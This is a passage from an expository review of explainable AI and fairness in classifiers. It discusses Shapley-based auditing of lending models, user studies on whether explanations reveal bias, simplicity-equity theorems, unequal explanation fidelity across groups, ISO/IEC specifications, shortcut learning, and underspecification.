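Begley and colleagues found the same pattern in census data. They trained a neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000 and compared it with a version whose output no longer depended on sex. In that version, sex accounted for none of the gap between men and women, but the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Marital status and family relationship accounted for more of it instead. The two versions made the same prediction for more than 98% of test cases.

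They also trained a version to satisfy demographic parity. In that network, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other features. The network used sex to make its predictions more equal, much as the second lender could use ethnicity.

Moving shares from one feature to another can't hide the total gap, but the lender could calculate that total without Shapley values, since it is just the difference in average output. The method adds a division of the gap among the features. A large share doesn't make a feature illegitimate, since the feature may predict repayment equally well in both groups. The mixed cases can also be unrealistic, as with other tests that replace some of a person's features.

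### What an auditor should measure

A developer can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a classifier's discrimination, and the survey by Deck and colleagues cites several studies that demonstrate this. An auditor should therefore measure outcome fairness directly, by comparing approval rates and error rates between groups. This may not require explanations at all, as some researchers cited in the survey argue.

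Calculating approval rates requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes two existing checks of this kind for hiring. New York City requires employers to report selection rates and the ratios between them, and under the "four-fifths rule" a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the first loan example, the ratio is 70/92, or 0.76, so the lender would fail the check even though ethnicity has zero attribution.

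Error rates are harder to measure because a lender rarely learns whether the people it denied would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them and track whether they repay, or look at how they handled loans from other lenders. Otherwise, it can tell from its records how many of its approvals were mistakes, but it can tell little about its denials.

How much an auditor can find out also depends on access to the model:

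- **A single explanation.** An applicant who sees only their own explanation has nothing to check it against. Deck and colleagues cite a formal proof that someone in this position can't detect a false one.
- **The ability to run the classifier.** An auditor can compare approval rates on a realistic set of applicants. Running pairs of cases that differ only in ethnicity will reveal direct use of ethnicity, but it will miss proxies.
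- **The classifier itself and its training data.** An auditor can see which features the classifier uses, look for features that predict ethnicity, and test what happens to the gap after a change.

Even someone with full access to the classifier needs data about applicants to tell whether it is unfair. The lender's rule about missed payments and short histories is completely readable, but nobody can calculate the 22-point gap from it without knowing how common these are in each group.

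Procedural fairness, which means that the classifier judges every group by the same criteria, is even harder to establish. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify procedural fairness, because the answer depends on assumptions about cause and effect that the data alone can't justify.

Comparing decisions can also reveal bias that explanations leave out, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with religion and loan approvals.

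### Do people recognise an unfair classifier from its explanations?

Many systems leave the final decision to a person. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the hope that explanations will help this person notice when the AI's advice is discriminatory.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 people and a simple model that used race, among other features, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Half the participants judged a version trained on the original data, and half judged a version trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. Each person saw six predictions with one of four kinds of explanation and rated how fair each prediction was from 1 to 7. In two of the six cases, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction of the model trained on the original data.

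Participants rated those two cases as less fair than the others. The difference was larger when the explanation was about the individual case, for example by stating what would have changed the prediction, than when it described the whole model. People can therefore recognise direct use of race, at least when an explanation points it out.

Participants who were told that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white gave lower fairness ratings only if they already considered it unfair to use race. The third of participants who thought using race was fair or had no strong view didn't rate the model trained on the original data as less fair than the adjusted one.

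Proxies are harder to spot. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men.

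Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender but not when it used university. In both cases, the explanations made people more likely to accept the model's biased predictions.

Participants noticed the unfairness caused by the proxy more often, and gave women more favourable predictions, when they were told that the model's approval rates were unequal and how strongly each university was associated with women. This supports measuring outcomes directly, because the most useful information for reviewers came from an audit of the model and its data. A lender could similarly tell its loan officers that short credit histories are three times as common in one ethnic group and that this accounts for most of the approval gap.

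### Do people correct unfair decisions?

Even if people reject an unfair classifier's advice, their own decisions may be no better. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. An AI gave a recommendation for each. Its only mistakes were to label some women professors as teachers and some men teachers as professors, in line with gender stereotypes.

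Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group had no explanations, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband".

| Explanation | Accuracy | Fairness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | Not asked |
| Job-related words | 56.9% | 3.53 |
| Gendered words | 58.0% | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Participants would have scored 57% by copying the AI. The fairness ratings differed by one point, although the AI gave both groups identical recommendations. A developer who wants a biased classifier to seem fair therefore has a reason to choose explanations that show only features that seem legitimate.

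Gallaga notes in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw the gendered words rejected the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, but they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Across both groups, participants who rated the AI least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair rejected 31%.

The explanations still changed how the mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than male ones. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to about 10 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. With job-related words highlighted, the gap grew.

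The gendered explanations made decisions fairer by the error-rate criterion, halving the gap. That is useful if the purpose of the review is to spread errors more evenly. But the explanations failed if reviewers are meant to find the people the AI has misjudged. A reviewer who distrusted every stereotyped recommendation might have had much the same effect.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested the effect of showing people an AI's bias directly. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in three settings: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's racial bias and the features that contributed to it. For each participant, they measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group's was higher.

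| Setting | Decisions per person | Average racial gap in accuracy | Average gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With advice | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

The experiment gives little evidence that the charts reduced bias, although Daish and colleagues conclude that they made decisions fairer. Participants made more decisions in the settings with advice, and gaps that arise by chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column gives the average gap for someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time, about as often as participants were in every setting. The observed gaps follow these figures closely. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers not significant, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large.

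The charts also contained no useful information, because the researchers generated the bias figures at random and the advice was right only half the time. A better test would use a real model with a known bias and the same number of decisions in each setting.

### Which claims about fairness survive?

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness and found seven recurring claims. They raise objections to each.

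| Claimed benefit of explanations | Main objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair in some general sense | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can fully understand a model that is unfair |
| They let people report on whether a model is fair | A low attribution for a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about which differences between groups are unjust |
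| They help remove unfairness | Suppressing a protected characteristic leaves its proxies and can harm groups with different patterns |
| They help people judge whether a system is fair | The provider chooses what to show and can mislead people |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust a system that treats them unfairly |
| They help people apply their own ideas of fairness | Explanations often lack the relevant information, so human review may only lend approval to the model's decisions |

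The objection to making systems seem fairer is especially strong. Deck and colleagues cite research in which people's sense of fairness depended mainly on whether the decision favoured them. They also describe an experiment that shows why providers have an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to expose an unfair decision. They suggest aiming instead for people to consider a system fair only when it is.

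The survey finds three common faults across the seven claims. Authors are often vague about what kind of fairness they mean, don't say why using a protected characteristic would be wrong, or expect more from explanation methods than the methods can do. The survey doesn't reject explanations altogether, but recommends that authors state which method they use, which kind of fairness it serves, how it helps, and who benefits.

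The best reply to the criticism is that certifying fairness was the wrong goal, and that explanations can still help people diagnose unfairness and contest decisions. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and Speith, 2024) develops this view by distinguishing eight fairness aims at different stages of an AI system's life and discussing how explanations could help with each.

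The reply is convincing for diagnosis. The lender's approval rates show a 22-point gap but not its cause. The Shapley division attributes 18 of those points to short credit histories, so the lender knows what to investigate. It can check whether people with short histories repay more often in the second group, and perhaps add records of rent payments or credit from other countries. It can then retrain the classifier and measure the gap again. If the explanation was misleading, the new measurement will show that the change didn't work.

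Group statistics are of little use to someone contesting an individual decision, but an explanation can help. A loan applicant who learns that the lender counted a missed payment can show that the bank recorded it by mistake. Deck and colleagues point out that correcting decisions also requires an appeals process, because an explanation alone doesn't change the outcome. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* similarly treats automatic bias checks as insufficient on their own and recommends sending suspicious decisions to human reviewers. A threshold for suspicion that is too low would flood reviewers with sound decisions, while one that is too high would miss harmful ones.

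Applicants also find it hard to contest discrimination because each sees only their own case, and an explanation that mentions a short credit history will look reasonable to nearly all of them. Even a consumer group that collected hundreds of these explanations would know only why the lender had denied those people. To show that the lender approved one ethnic group much more often than another, it would also need to know how many people from each group had applied.

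## Are simple classifiers and their explanations equally good for every group?

A short rule and a post-hoc explanation can each serve one group worse than another. The rule may lump a disadvantaged group's strongest applicants together with weaker ones, and the explanation may describe an opaque classifier's decisions less accurately for some groups than for others.

### Merging strong applicants with weak ones

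*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves two results about the first problem. In its model, every applicant has some yes/no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. A function f gives each applicant's true quality, such as the chance of repaying a loan. The decision-maker ranks the applicants and accepts a fixed share from the top. Efficiency is the average f of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group.

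A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, as a leaf of a decision tree does, and everyone in it gets the cell's average f. The model makes three assumptions:

- Group has no effect on f, so two applicants with the same features have the same f.
- The disadvantaged group becomes steadily rarer as f rises. If f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where μ is the share of the population with those features in the advantaged group (A) or the disadvantaged one (D).
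- No two different sets of applicants have the same average f by coincidence. Ignoring a feature therefore always loses information.

By the first theorem, for any such rule that merges applicants of different quality, another rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. By the second, adding group membership to a rule that ignores it raises efficiency and lowers equity.

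Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 60 loans. Applicants with a good rent record repay 90% of the time, and the rest repay 50% of the time. A good record is held by 75 people in the advantaged group and 25 in the disadvantaged group. When the lender can't tell applicants apart, it chooses among them at random.

| How the lender ranks applicants | Loans to advantaged group | Loans to disadvantaged group | Loans repaid, on average |
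|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one cell | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with good records first, then everyone else | 20 | 40 | 46 |
| By group only | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| By rent record only | 45 | 15 | 54 |
| By rent record, with ties going to the disadvantaged group | 35 | 25 | 54 |

Merging the 25 disadvantaged applicants with good records into the general pool, as the first row does, cuts their group's loans from 40 to 30 and total loans repaid from 46 to 42. The proof of the first theorem undoes such mergers by taking some of the best disadvantaged applicants, or some of the weakest advantaged ones, out of a cell that contains both groups and ranking them separately. The proof is harder when a rule's merged cells never mix the groups. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must rank some advantaged applicants above disadvantaged ones with identical features, so it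 can still be improved.

The third row illustrates the second theorem. A lender that ignores rent records expects 80% of the advantaged group and 60% of the disadvantaged group to repay. If it cares only about repayment, it gains by considering which group applicants belong to, and the disadvantaged applicants get no loans. A lender that uses rent records has no such incentive, because group membership then adds no information.

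Group membership can even be a more useful predictor than a feature that affects the outcome. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, an applicant is a good payer if at least two of three features are favourable. Suppose each feature is independently favourable for 90% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group, and the groups are equally large. If a lender funds half the applicants and may check only one fact about each, 97% of those it funds will be good payers if it checks group, and 91% if it checks any one of the features.

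Something similar may have happened in hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race to guess who had a record.

### What the theorems do not establish

Replacing a simple classifier with a more accurate one can hurt the disadvantaged group, as the fourth row of the table shows. Ranking by rent record alone gives that group 15 loans, half as many as the lottery does. Under the second assumption, the disadvantaged group becomes rarer as f rises, so ranking by f alone gives it the smallest share that any group-blind rule could.

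Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same pattern in their own example, where the full ranking is less equitable than a simple rule at one acceptance rate. They consider it misleading to infer that simple rules are fairer, because a third rule beats the simple one on both counts. But the third rule uses group membership, as does the second row of the table, and the law might forbid that. They reply that "group" often means something like region or schooling, which admissions offices already take into account, and that lawmakers need to know what would be lost under a ban.

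The assumptions also exclude many real cases. In the earlier example of applicants with medium credit histories, the same history predicted different repayment rates in the two groups, so group affected f. In the model, f is known, but a lender has to estimate it, and with few past applicants a more complex classifier can be less accurate than a simple one.

A lower average in the disadvantaged group is not enough for the theorems either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where that group averages 0.174 and the advantaged group 0.182, yet the disadvantaged group has the higher average at each value of the main feature (0.825 against 0.72 at one value, and 0.05 against 0.047 at the other). In this case, a rule based on that feature and group membership can't be made both more efficient and more equitable, and adding group membership to a rule that uses only the feature helps the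 disadvantaged group.

The results cover decision trees and rules that drop features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether the results extend to linear models, which include many scorecards used in lending. For a somewhat wider class of simplified rules, they give an example where every improved rule has to choose at random between identical applicants, which a lender would struggle to explain.

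The usual defence of simple rules is that people can inspect them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that such rules may be easier to audit and may allow more people to take part in writing them. Their theorems compare only outcomes, not how easily someone could find a fault. In the loan example, anyone who reads a rule that leaves out rent records can ask who is in the merged cell and test whether those records separate good payers from bad ones. This is a good defence if someone runs the test and the lender acts on the result. But each repair adds a condition, which makes the rule less simple.

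### Explanations that fit some groups better

Many post-hoc methods explain a classifier by imitating it with a simpler model, called a surrogate. A surrogate that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for a small group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's classifier on 873 of 900 applicants in one group and 77 of 100 in another. Overall agreement is 95%, but the surrogate gets the classifier's decision wrong for nearly a quarter of the smaller group.

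Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates of the whole classifier, a small tree and a GAM. The table shows the LIME results, measured as agreement with the classifier in percentage points. The bar exam dataset has five groups, so its gap is the average over all pairs of groups.

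| Prediction | Groups | Gap between groups, logistic regression | Gap between groups, neural network | Worst group below average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps are large in two datasets and small in the others. The surrogates of the whole network did better on the income data, with gaps of 2.4 and 3.4 points, but on the bar exam data the worst-served racial group was still 13.5 points (GAM) and 11.5 points (tree) below average. The worst-served group wasn't always a minority.

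SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature. This is weak evidence that its explanations are equally good for every group, because the Shapley values add up to reproduce every decision by design, even when the individual values are misleading. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as developers often do to keep explanations short.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that the surrogate's gap in approval rates, a measure of outcome fairness, differs from the classifier's by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups. If the classifier approves 92% of one group and 70% of another, and the surrogate approves 92% and 78%, the surrogate has a gap of 14 points instead of 22. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, a surrogate can be wrong about many people in one group and still have the same gap as the classifier.

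Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested the attributions themselves. They compared men and women in data on German loans and student performance, and racial groups in the COMPAS data on reoffending. For each dataset, they applied six explanation methods to a logistic regression and a neural network.

| Measure | Significant gaps between groups |
|---|---|
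| How far the prediction moves when noise changes all but the top five features | 11 of 36 |
| How many of the top five features match the model's largest weights (logistic regression only) | 2 of 18 |
| How many features the explanation uses | 11 of 36 |
| Stability under small changes to the input | 5 of 36 |
| Repeatability over several runs | 1 of 36 |

In total, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) were significant, and chance alone would produce about eight. SHAP had significant gaps in 8 of its 27 comparisons and LIME in 3. SHAP had no gaps in the other study, but the two studies measured different things.

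These counts show how often gaps occurred, not whether they were large enough to matter. Each test compared five random splits of the same data, and because the splits overlap, the tests probably overstate how certain the gaps are. Gaps in the number of features aren't necessarily faults, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because the classifier may really use more features for one group.

### Causes and remedies

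One likely cause of the gaps between groups is a mismatch between the explanation and the classifier. LIME's weighted sums suit a logistic regression better than a neural network. If more of one group's members lie where the network's score bends sharply, that group gets worse explanations. In Dai and colleagues' study, 7 of the 11 significant gaps in the noise test involved neural networks.

Ordinary features that reveal a person's group may also cause the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict group from the other features in all four datasets. When they kept only ten features of the intensive care data that contained little information about sex, the surrogates' gaps in agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. But gaps of up to 6.6 points remained in AUC, which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's ranking of cases. Unequal group sizes can't fully explain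 the gaps, which persisted after the researchers trained the classifiers on equal numbers from each group.

Training a fairer classifier gave mixed results. On the bar exam data, it reduced the tree's gap in agreement from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When the researchers reduced the difference in predicted pass rates to about one point, the network predicted a pass for more than 99% of students, which made it easy to imitate for every group but useless as a classifier.

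They also tried changing how the explanations are trained. Training LIME further on the examples it first got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though not on the reoffending data. Balancing the groups in the tree's training data didn't consistently narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

The survey by Popoola and Sheppard is the main guide to later work, though they developed some of the methods it covers. In their experiments on reoffending data, the stability of SHAP explanations did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.96), but it did when they averaged SHAP with LIME (p = 0.002). Their training method, FairX, reduced differences between groups' attributions by 65% to 83% on four datasets while keeping predictive performance competitive. The reduction is unsurprising because FairX penalises those differences during training, and it doesn't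 show that the explanations became more faithful for anyone.

The practical effect of the gaps is less certain. In a simulation by Balagopalan and colleagues, larger gaps could make decisions less accurate for some groups. This is plausible for large gaps, since people in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues learned little from the less faithful heatmaps.

### Different reasons for the same decision

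An explanation can be perfectly faithful for everyone and still show that the classifier uses different criteria for different groups, which procedural fairness rules out. Popoola and Sheppard trace the idea of procedural fairness to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's work in the 1970s and later studies, which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they consider the process fair.

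Suppose a lender uses these denial scores, with the usual threshold of 0.5.

| | Neither | Missed payments only | Short history only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Second group | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

In both groups, the lender denies only applicants who have both missed payments and a short history. But for a denied applicant in the first group, the Shapley values are 0.475 for missed payments and 0.225 for short history, and in the second group they are swapped.

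Popoola and Sheppard define a fair explanation system as one where, for applicants alike in all relevant features, the distribution of explanations doesn't depend on group:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, A is the protected characteristic, and X_rel contains the relevant features, which exclude A and its proxies. The equation must hold for all groups a and b and every x.

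The Shapley values above fail this test. Counterfactual explanations of the same classifier pass it, because removing either mark would lead to approval in both groups. The result therefore depends on both the classifier and the explanation method. A lender that sent everyone the same three numbers would also pass, no matter how unfair its classifier was.

The result also depends on which features count as relevant, and that can't be settled by calculation. The lender described earlier approved 92% of one ethnic group and 70% of the other because short credit histories were more common in the second. If credit history counts as relevant, applicants with the same answers get the same explanation, and the lender passes. If it counts as a proxy for ethnicity, the test compares applicants with the same payment record. Short history then appears as a reason three times as often in the second group,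 and the lender fails.

Even identical explanations may not be equally useful. "Build a longer credit history" is harder advice for a recent immigrant to follow than for someone who has just missed the lender's cut-off. Popoola and Sheppard therefore add requirements that acting on an explanation should be about equally difficult for each group and that each group should be equally able to understand it. They know of no metric for whether groups are equally able to understand an explanation.

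### Can post-hoc methods certify procedural fairness?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that post-hoc explanations can never certify procedural fairness. They base this partly on the proposition that, for any explanation method that uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, some fair classifier and some unfair one produce the same distribution of explanations. They only sketch a proof, using a hypothetical classifier that behaves fairly on every case an auditor tries but unfairly on real applicants.

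Such deception is possible in practice. Dylan Slack and colleagues built discriminatory classifiers that detected the unusual inputs LIME and SHAP generate and didn't discriminate on them. An auditor who relies on those tools alone can't rule this out. But the claim is too broad as stated. It holds only if the auditor leaves some inputs untried or the lender can tell an audit from an application. The classifier in the last table has only eight possible inputs, so an auditor who could run the deployed version on all eight would know everything about its behaviour.

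The proposition is also hard to reconcile with the definition, which depends only on explanations. If two classifiers get the same explanation for every applicant, either both meet the definition or both fail it. One of them can be secretly unfair only if "unfair" refers to the classifier's actual reasons or to applicants the auditor never examined.

Popoola and Sheppard's equation compares different people who share relevant features, so an auditor with enough applicants of each kind can estimate both sides of it. Their causal argument, that nobody observes the same person as a member of two groups, matters instead for the question of what explanation an applicant would have received if born into the other group. A different ethnicity might have changed that applicant's schooling, income and credit history. The auditor still makes causal assumptions when deciding which features are proxies.

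A narrower warning still holds: passing a post-hoc audit doesn't prove that a classifier uses the same criteria for everyone. Popoola and Sheppard recommend requiring the same criteria during training or using interpretable models. Reading a classifier shows whether it uses group membership directly, but, as they acknowledge, even full access doesn't settle the causal question.

### Do fairness, accuracy and explainability conflict?

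Popoola and Sheppard also describe a "fairness-accuracy-explainability trilemma". Explainability here amounts to procedural fairness, which concerns whether groups get the same reasons, not whether anyone understands them. The main evidence comes from experiments by Germino and colleagues, in which optimising any two of accuracy, outcome fairness and procedural fairness usually left the third unsatisfied. Developers therefore can't expect to achieve the third just by optimising the other two, but the experiments don't rule out achieving all three together.

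The same survey also reports contrary results. Zhao and colleagues found that improving explanation fairness also improved outcome fairness. On the COMPAS data, adding only an outcome-fairness penalty made procedural fairness 14% worse, but training for both kinds of fairness improved it by 24%. Wang and colleagues found all four combinations of fair or unfair outcomes with fair or unfair procedures across eight datasets, which suggests that outcome fairness and procedural fairness are largely separate.

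When groups repay loans at different rates, a classifier generally can't satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (predicted probabilities that match actual rates) together. These criteria all concern outcomes, and the proof doesn't involve explanations. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems do involve simplicity, but under their assumptions a simple rule is both less efficient and less equitable than some other rule, so a lender who uses it isn't trading one for the other.

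A general trilemma also has an easy counterexample. The lender with two sets of scores could use the first group's scores for everyone without changing any decision. Accuracy and outcome fairness would therefore stay the same, and applicants with the same answers would get the same Shapley values.

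## Why does explainability matter if the specification asks only for accuracy and fairness?

A lender buying a classifier could take its acceptance tests from two ISO/IEC technical specifications. TS 4213 defines accuracy and covers error rates, speed, energy consumption and tests of statistical significance. TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers bias. Neither table of contents lists a clause on explainability.

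The June 2024 final draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791 lists explainable AI as one of 13 algorithmic and training techniques against bias, and suggests using it to detect and monitor bias. The draft also requires an organisation to explain any difference in correctness between groups. A lender could do that by pointing out that it has made fewer loans to one group, without giving the reasons for any individual decision.

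ISO/IEC marked TS 4213 for revision in May 2024. The planned replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), is a draft dated July 2026. It covers more kinds of task, but its stated scope is still performance measurement.

A classifier could therefore pass every test in a specification based on these documents without anyone knowing why it approves or denies people.

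### What a test score leaves open

TS 4213 itself gives the example of a developer who wants a system to distinguish cats from dogs but has only high-resolution pictures of cats and low-resolution pictures of dogs. The classifier can learn to sort the pictures by resolution instead of by animal. ISO/IEC calls this a channel effect, because resolution reflects how the pictures were collected rather than what they show.

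Suppose one classifier uses the animals' appearance and gets 97% of pictures right, while another uses only the pictures' resolution. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, the second classifier scores 100%, and a buyer who compares accuracy will choose it. On a new collection, where half the pictures of each kind of animal are high-resolution, the first classifier still scores 97% and the second scores 50%, the same as guessing.

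Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it has happened in medical classifiers. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, and another trained to diagnose skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink is a good clue in old photographs, but it is useless if the classifier is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

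ISO/IEC suggests balancing the channels, for example by including equal shares of high-resolution pictures for both animals. This works without any explanation of the classifier, but only if the developer has noticed that resolution differs. TS 4213 also says that reports should describe known channel effects, but this doesn't help with unknown ones.

Fairness tests, like accuracy tests, can fail to distinguish classifiers that use different rules. Suppose, as before, that the lender's records include a "late fees" column that always matches missed payments. One classifier denies applicants with missed payments and a short credit history, and another denies those with late fees and a short history. They make the same decision about every applicant, so they have the same accuracy, error rates and approval gap between groups. Then the lender stops charging late fees. The first classifier's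 decisions don't change, but the second now approves everyone.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known real case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project rejected them and used logistic regression.

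A less accurate system with readable rules had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions might have sent patients with asthma home.

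No test on the hospital's records would have caught this. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The records show only the 5% death rate, so a model that predicts 5% matches them exactly. Comparing its errors for patients with and without asthma would show nothing wrong either. But if a hospital followed the model and sent 1,000 asthma patients home, 200 would die instead of 50. Correcting the model would make it look less accurate on the test data.

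The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural network, such as removing the feature or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on records of 14,199 patients. The model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features, and its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Its curves showed the asthma effect again, along with lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve without retraining the rest of the model.

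Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the asthma pattern is right for some purposes. An insurer estimating its costs should use it, because the insurer wants to know how patients will do under the care they normally get. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would do without that care, so using the model there would endanger them, even though its accuracy is the same.

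The story shows that a dangerous classifier can do well on a test, but it is weaker evidence for the value of explanations. Nobody inspected the neural network to confirm that it had learned the asthma rule. The researchers inferred this from a readable rule-based system trained on the same data. That system therefore helped mainly by exposing a problem in the records, as readable models did in Rudin's work on the electrical grid. Doctors still had to explain why the pattern existed.

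### Equal scores, different classifiers

In the cat and dog example, the shortcut gets the best test score, so every training run will tend to produce a classifier that uses it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem, in which good and bad classifiers get the same score and which one the developer gets is a matter of chance. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. Those classifiers belong to a Rashomon set, and the concern here is how differently they behave in use.

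Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting point and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Yet pairs of these classifiers disagreed on 16% of the test pictures, on average. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large, and accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict which classifier would do best.

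The same thing happened in systems designed for real use. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease did about equally well on the standard test, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Ten versions of a skin disease classifier differed in their accuracy on different skin types, though the evidence was clearest for one type. A fairness test of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if the developer changes only the random seed.

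The result was clearer for language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. To measure each version's reliance on stereotypes, they compared its gender associations for various jobs with the share of workers in those jobs who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. A developer who checks for this can therefore choose a less stereotyped version with little or no loss of accuracy.

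Readable models with similar accuracy can also differ in how they use the same features. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of training generalized additive models on ten datasets. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, three models had similar accuracy, but race had almost no effect in one and a strong effect in another. The length of a defendant's stay in custody made no difference to predicted risk in one model, while in another the risk rose steeply with it.

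Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, so different curves mean that the models make their predictions differently. A lender that reads an accurate additive model learns how that classifier works, but it shouldn't conclude that the curves also describe how borrowers behave.

The model that showed almost no effect of race used few features, and Chang and colleagues warn that such sparse models can hide bias by relying on features correlated with race. Sparse models can also leave out information that matters only to small groups. On census data, the sparse model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 5% higher overall than that of a model using more features, but 19% higher for the smallest racial category, which had only 271 people. On the COMPAS data, the sparse model's loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but this figure is based on only 31 people.

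D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, rather than explanations, as the remedy. These check specific behaviours that the standard test does not. A developer can compare results across groups, test on data from a new camera, or change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes. Underspecification is therefore as much a reason for better tests as for explainability. But someone has to think of each test, and a good explanation might suggest which ones to run.

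### Do explanations reveal unexpected faults?

Ribeiro and colleagues reported an early success with explanations in their paper on LIME. They trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow. They then showed 27 students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes that fitted the snow pattern. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its predictions. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

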